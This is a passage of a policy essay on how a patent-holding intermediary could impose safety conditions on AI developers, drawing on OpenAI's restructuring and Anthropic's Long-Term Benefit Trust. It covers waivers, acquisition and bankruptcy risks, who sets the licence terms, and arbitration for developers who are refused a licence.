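OpenAI began in 2015 as a Delaware non-profit and later built its business inside a for-profit company that the non-profit controlled. In December 2024 it proposed to turn the business into a public benefit corporation and give the non-profit shares in exchange for its control. OpenAI said it needed more capital than it had expected, and that investors wanted ordinary shares and "less structural bespokeness". Dorff, a law professor at UCLA, was sceptical, because the existing structure already let investors earn up to 100 times what they put in.

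The attorneys general of Delaware and California reviewed the plan, and under pressure from them OpenAI agreed to leave the non-profit in control. The restructuring went ahead in October 2025. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which OpenAI signed, contains several terms that an intermediary could copy:

- The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the directors of the business and can remove them.
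- The business needs the foundation's written consent to change its mission or sell material assets.
- On safety and security questions, directors may consider only the mission, not the shareholders' financial interests.
- A foundation committee can halt the release of a model, even one that meets the company's own risk thresholds.
- The foundation must give the attorney general 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control or of mission.

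The rule about safety questions would be particularly useful. If a developer offered to pay the intermediary double the royalty for a waiver, the directors could not count the money as a reason to grant it.

A non-profit also has an outside enforcer. In Delaware this is the attorney general, who represents the non-profit's beneficiaries (in OpenAI's case, "all of humanity"), according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). But an attorney general is an elected official with many other duties, and may not notice that a small licensing company has stopped checking its licensees.

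OpenAI's arrangement has other weaknesses. The foundation's control depends on a special class of shares, which its board can give up. Many of its directors also sit on the board of the business. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of non-profit law, told Stokel-Walker that with so much overlap "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". The Delaware settlement required only two foundation directors, including the chair of the safety committee, to stay off the business's board. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), Robert Weissman of the campaign group Public Citizen called the non-profit's control "illusory", saying there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business.

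### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic set up its Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, by Morley, Berger and Simmerman, three lawyers who designed the trust, explains the founders' reasoning. The founders believed that AI might soon become immensely powerful, that laws and norms did not yet restrain the companies building it, and that Anthropic could lead on safety only if it succeeded commercially. They therefore wanted a structure that committed the company to its mission but still let investors profit.

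The trust has a special share that elects four of Anthropic's seven directors. The trustees have no financial stake in the company and appoint their own successors. When Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026, its founders received 50.1 percent of the general shareholder vote, enough to fill the other three seats. Ordinary investors therefore cannot vote out the board over a costly safety decision. Anthropic's filing called the founders "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*.

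The trustees' independence is open to question, though. Anthropic chose the first trustees, and Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, reports that one trustee, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, left in August to become an Anthropic executive. There is no sign that this affected his decisions as a trustee, but any trustee who hoped for such a job would have a reason to avoid confronting the company. The intermediary could bar its own trustees from working for it or its licensees for several years after they leave.

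A trust also has to use its powers. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) reports that one of the four board seats that Anthropic's trust fills fell vacant in May 2026 and was still empty in early October. The trust had therefore chosen only three of the six serving directors, and the chief executive could break a tie.

The trust has no authority over strategy or daily management (Popular AI, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, 2026), so its influence over particular models is mostly indirect. Anthropic's chief executive and one other officer normally decide whether a risk assessment is adequate, but the board and the trust must both approve it if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the risks that other companies' AI already poses.

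Few outsiders could make the trustees do their job. Only an investor or group that has held 10 percent of the relevant votes for at least a year can enforce the trust agreement, as Sharma (2026) notes in *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*. The original design also let a large enough majority of shareholders change the trust without the trustees' consent, which Morley and colleagues describe as a failsafe to protect shareholders. An intermediary should leave out this failsafe, because its shareholders could use it to remove the safety conditions.

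### Living on the developers' royalties

The intermediary would have only a handful of customers, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI have millions, and it would have to police all of them. Suppose it spends $30 million a year and five developers each pay it $8 million a year. It could suspend one and still cover its costs, but suspending two would leave it $6 million short. Two unhappy developers could therefore put it in serious difficulty by threatening to leave together.

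A foundation could own the intermediary and pay its costs from an endowment. At a 4 percent return, an endowment of $750 million would provide $30 million a year. Some of the most likely donors made their money from AI. Anthropic's founders, for example, have promised to give away 80 percent of their wealth, according to ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026). If they endowed the intermediary with Anthropic shares, it could lose money whenever it made Anthropic delay a model. American tax law also generally stops a private foundation from holding more than a fifth of a company's voting shares, with an exception for some companies that give all their profits to charity.

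### Investors who want a waiver

If the intermediary needed investors, it could sell them shares without votes. Amazon and Google own 14.6 and 13.4 percent of Anthropic in shares that carry no general vote, according to Zinner's *Anthropic After the IPO* (2026). But Zinner points out that suppliers also have contractual rights, such as control over when Anthropic can draw on their financing. An investor in the intermediary could similarly promise money in instalments and withhold the next one until the board waived a safety condition.

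Publishing the licence and offering every developer the same terms would make secret favours harder. The Open Invention Network, the patent group that protects Linux, already uses a standard public agreement. The intermediary could also promise that any waiver it gave one developer would apply to all. A developer would then pay much less for a waiver, because its rivals would get one too. However, no developer would object if the intermediary waived a condition for everyone.

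The charter could therefore require a charity's consent to any waiver, and give the charity a special share to protect that right. As with OpenAI's foundation, this would work only if the charity kept the share and was willing to refuse consent. The charter could bar the charity from giving up the share except to another charity with the same purpose.

### If someone else gets the patents

A developer might find it cheaper to buy the intermediary than to obey it. With royalties of $40 million and costs of $30 million, the intermediary makes $10 million a year, so it might be worth $200 million. That is much less than the $850 million a single delay cost the developer in the earlier example.

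Directors of an ordinary Delaware company can find it hard to refuse a high bid. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, told the Associated Press that Elon Musk offered so much for Twitter that its directors would have breached their duties by turning him down. Directors of a public benefit corporation could probably refuse such an offer because of the buyer's plans, but no court has tested this. The law would also let them accept, so a charity with a veto over any sale of the company would give better protection.

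The same veto should cover a sale of the patents alone. A buyer takes a patent subject to existing licences, but might not be bound by all the seller's other promises. In *DataTreasury v. Wells Fargo* (2008), the Federal Circuit held that a patent's buyer was not bound by an arbitration clause in an earlier owner's licence, because the clause did not concern the right to use the invention. On the same reasoning, a buyer could argue that it had no duty to keep the auditor or to impose safety conditions on new licensees.

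The intermediary could agree with the university to sell only to a buyer that signed the same commitments. It could also give a charity the right to enforce the safety terms in each licence. Without such a right, nobody might act if the buyer ignored breaches. When N-Data demanded more for its networking patents than an earlier owner had promised to charge, companies that used the technology had good reason to complain, but AI developers would welcome a new owner dropping the safety conditions.

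Bankruptcy is harder to guard against, because the court would want to raise money for creditors, and the intermediary's main asset would be its patents, which an AI developer could bid for. If the bankrupt intermediary abandoned its licences, existing licensees could generally keep using the inventions as long as they kept paying royalties, but it is less clear that they would have to keep their safety promises.

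The intermediary could put the patents in a separate company with no loans, and require the charity's consent before that company filed for bankruptcy. But the company would still run up legal bills when it sued infringers, and an American bankruptcy court has refused to enforce a similar veto held by a lender. Or the university could keep the patents and grant the intermediary an exclusive licence that it could not transfer without consent, though courts have disagreed about whether a bankrupt company can transfer such a licence without that consent.

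### Who writes the terms?

The Open Invention Network is a poor model for deciding what the licence should require. Its board consists of senior executives from the companies that fund it, according to its fact sheet. Fortune (2015) counted seven such companies, while the many others that sign the licence accept its terms. SAIL, the patent pool for foundation models, also has a board of founding companies. This arrangement works well enough when everyone wants protection from lawsuits, but a safety intermediary run this way would let the largest developers write their own rules.

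A separate committee could write the safety terms instead, with members who held no shares in developers and received no royalties. Under CAITE, similarly, a broad community would choose the standards and a different body would enforce them. The committee would need advice from the inventors about what the technology can do, and from developers about what each condition would cost. It could publish drafts and answer comments from developers without giving them a vote.

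The intermediary would find it difficult to revise the terms once developers had signed. The Open Invention Network introduced a new licence in January 2026, but earlier members keep their old terms unless they sign again, according to its *OIN 2.0 License Agreement*. Those members have a reason to sign because the new licence covers more software, but a developer would have no such reason to accept stricter safety duties.

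The original licence could let the committee revise the terms every year, as long as the extra cost to the developer stayed within a set limit. If the limit were $10 million a year, the committee could add a test for a newly discovered danger, but it could not add a long pause without the developer's agreement. A higher limit would let the committee respond to larger dangers, but fewer developers would sign.

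### What could a refused developer do?

A developer that was refused a licence could not use the licence's arbitration clause. It could bring an antitrust suit, but this would be slow and hard to win. The intermediary could solve this problem by promising, in its contract with the university, to license any developer that accepted the published terms, and by giving applicants the right to enforce that promise through arbitration.

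If the intermediary refused a developer a licence, it would have to give written reasons. The developer and the intermediary could each choose one arbitrator, and those two would choose a third. The panel might have 60 days to decide whether the intermediary had applied its own terms correctly, and could order it to grant the licence if it had not. This would protect a developer if the intermediary refused it a licence as a favour to a rival.

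The panel should not be able to rewrite the terms, because developers would then appeal against every expensive condition. But a developer with good evidence that a condition made its models less safe would have to wait for the committee's next revision. McMahon's objection that nobody elected the patent owner would apply to the committee too, so the committee should at least have to publish its answer to that evidence.
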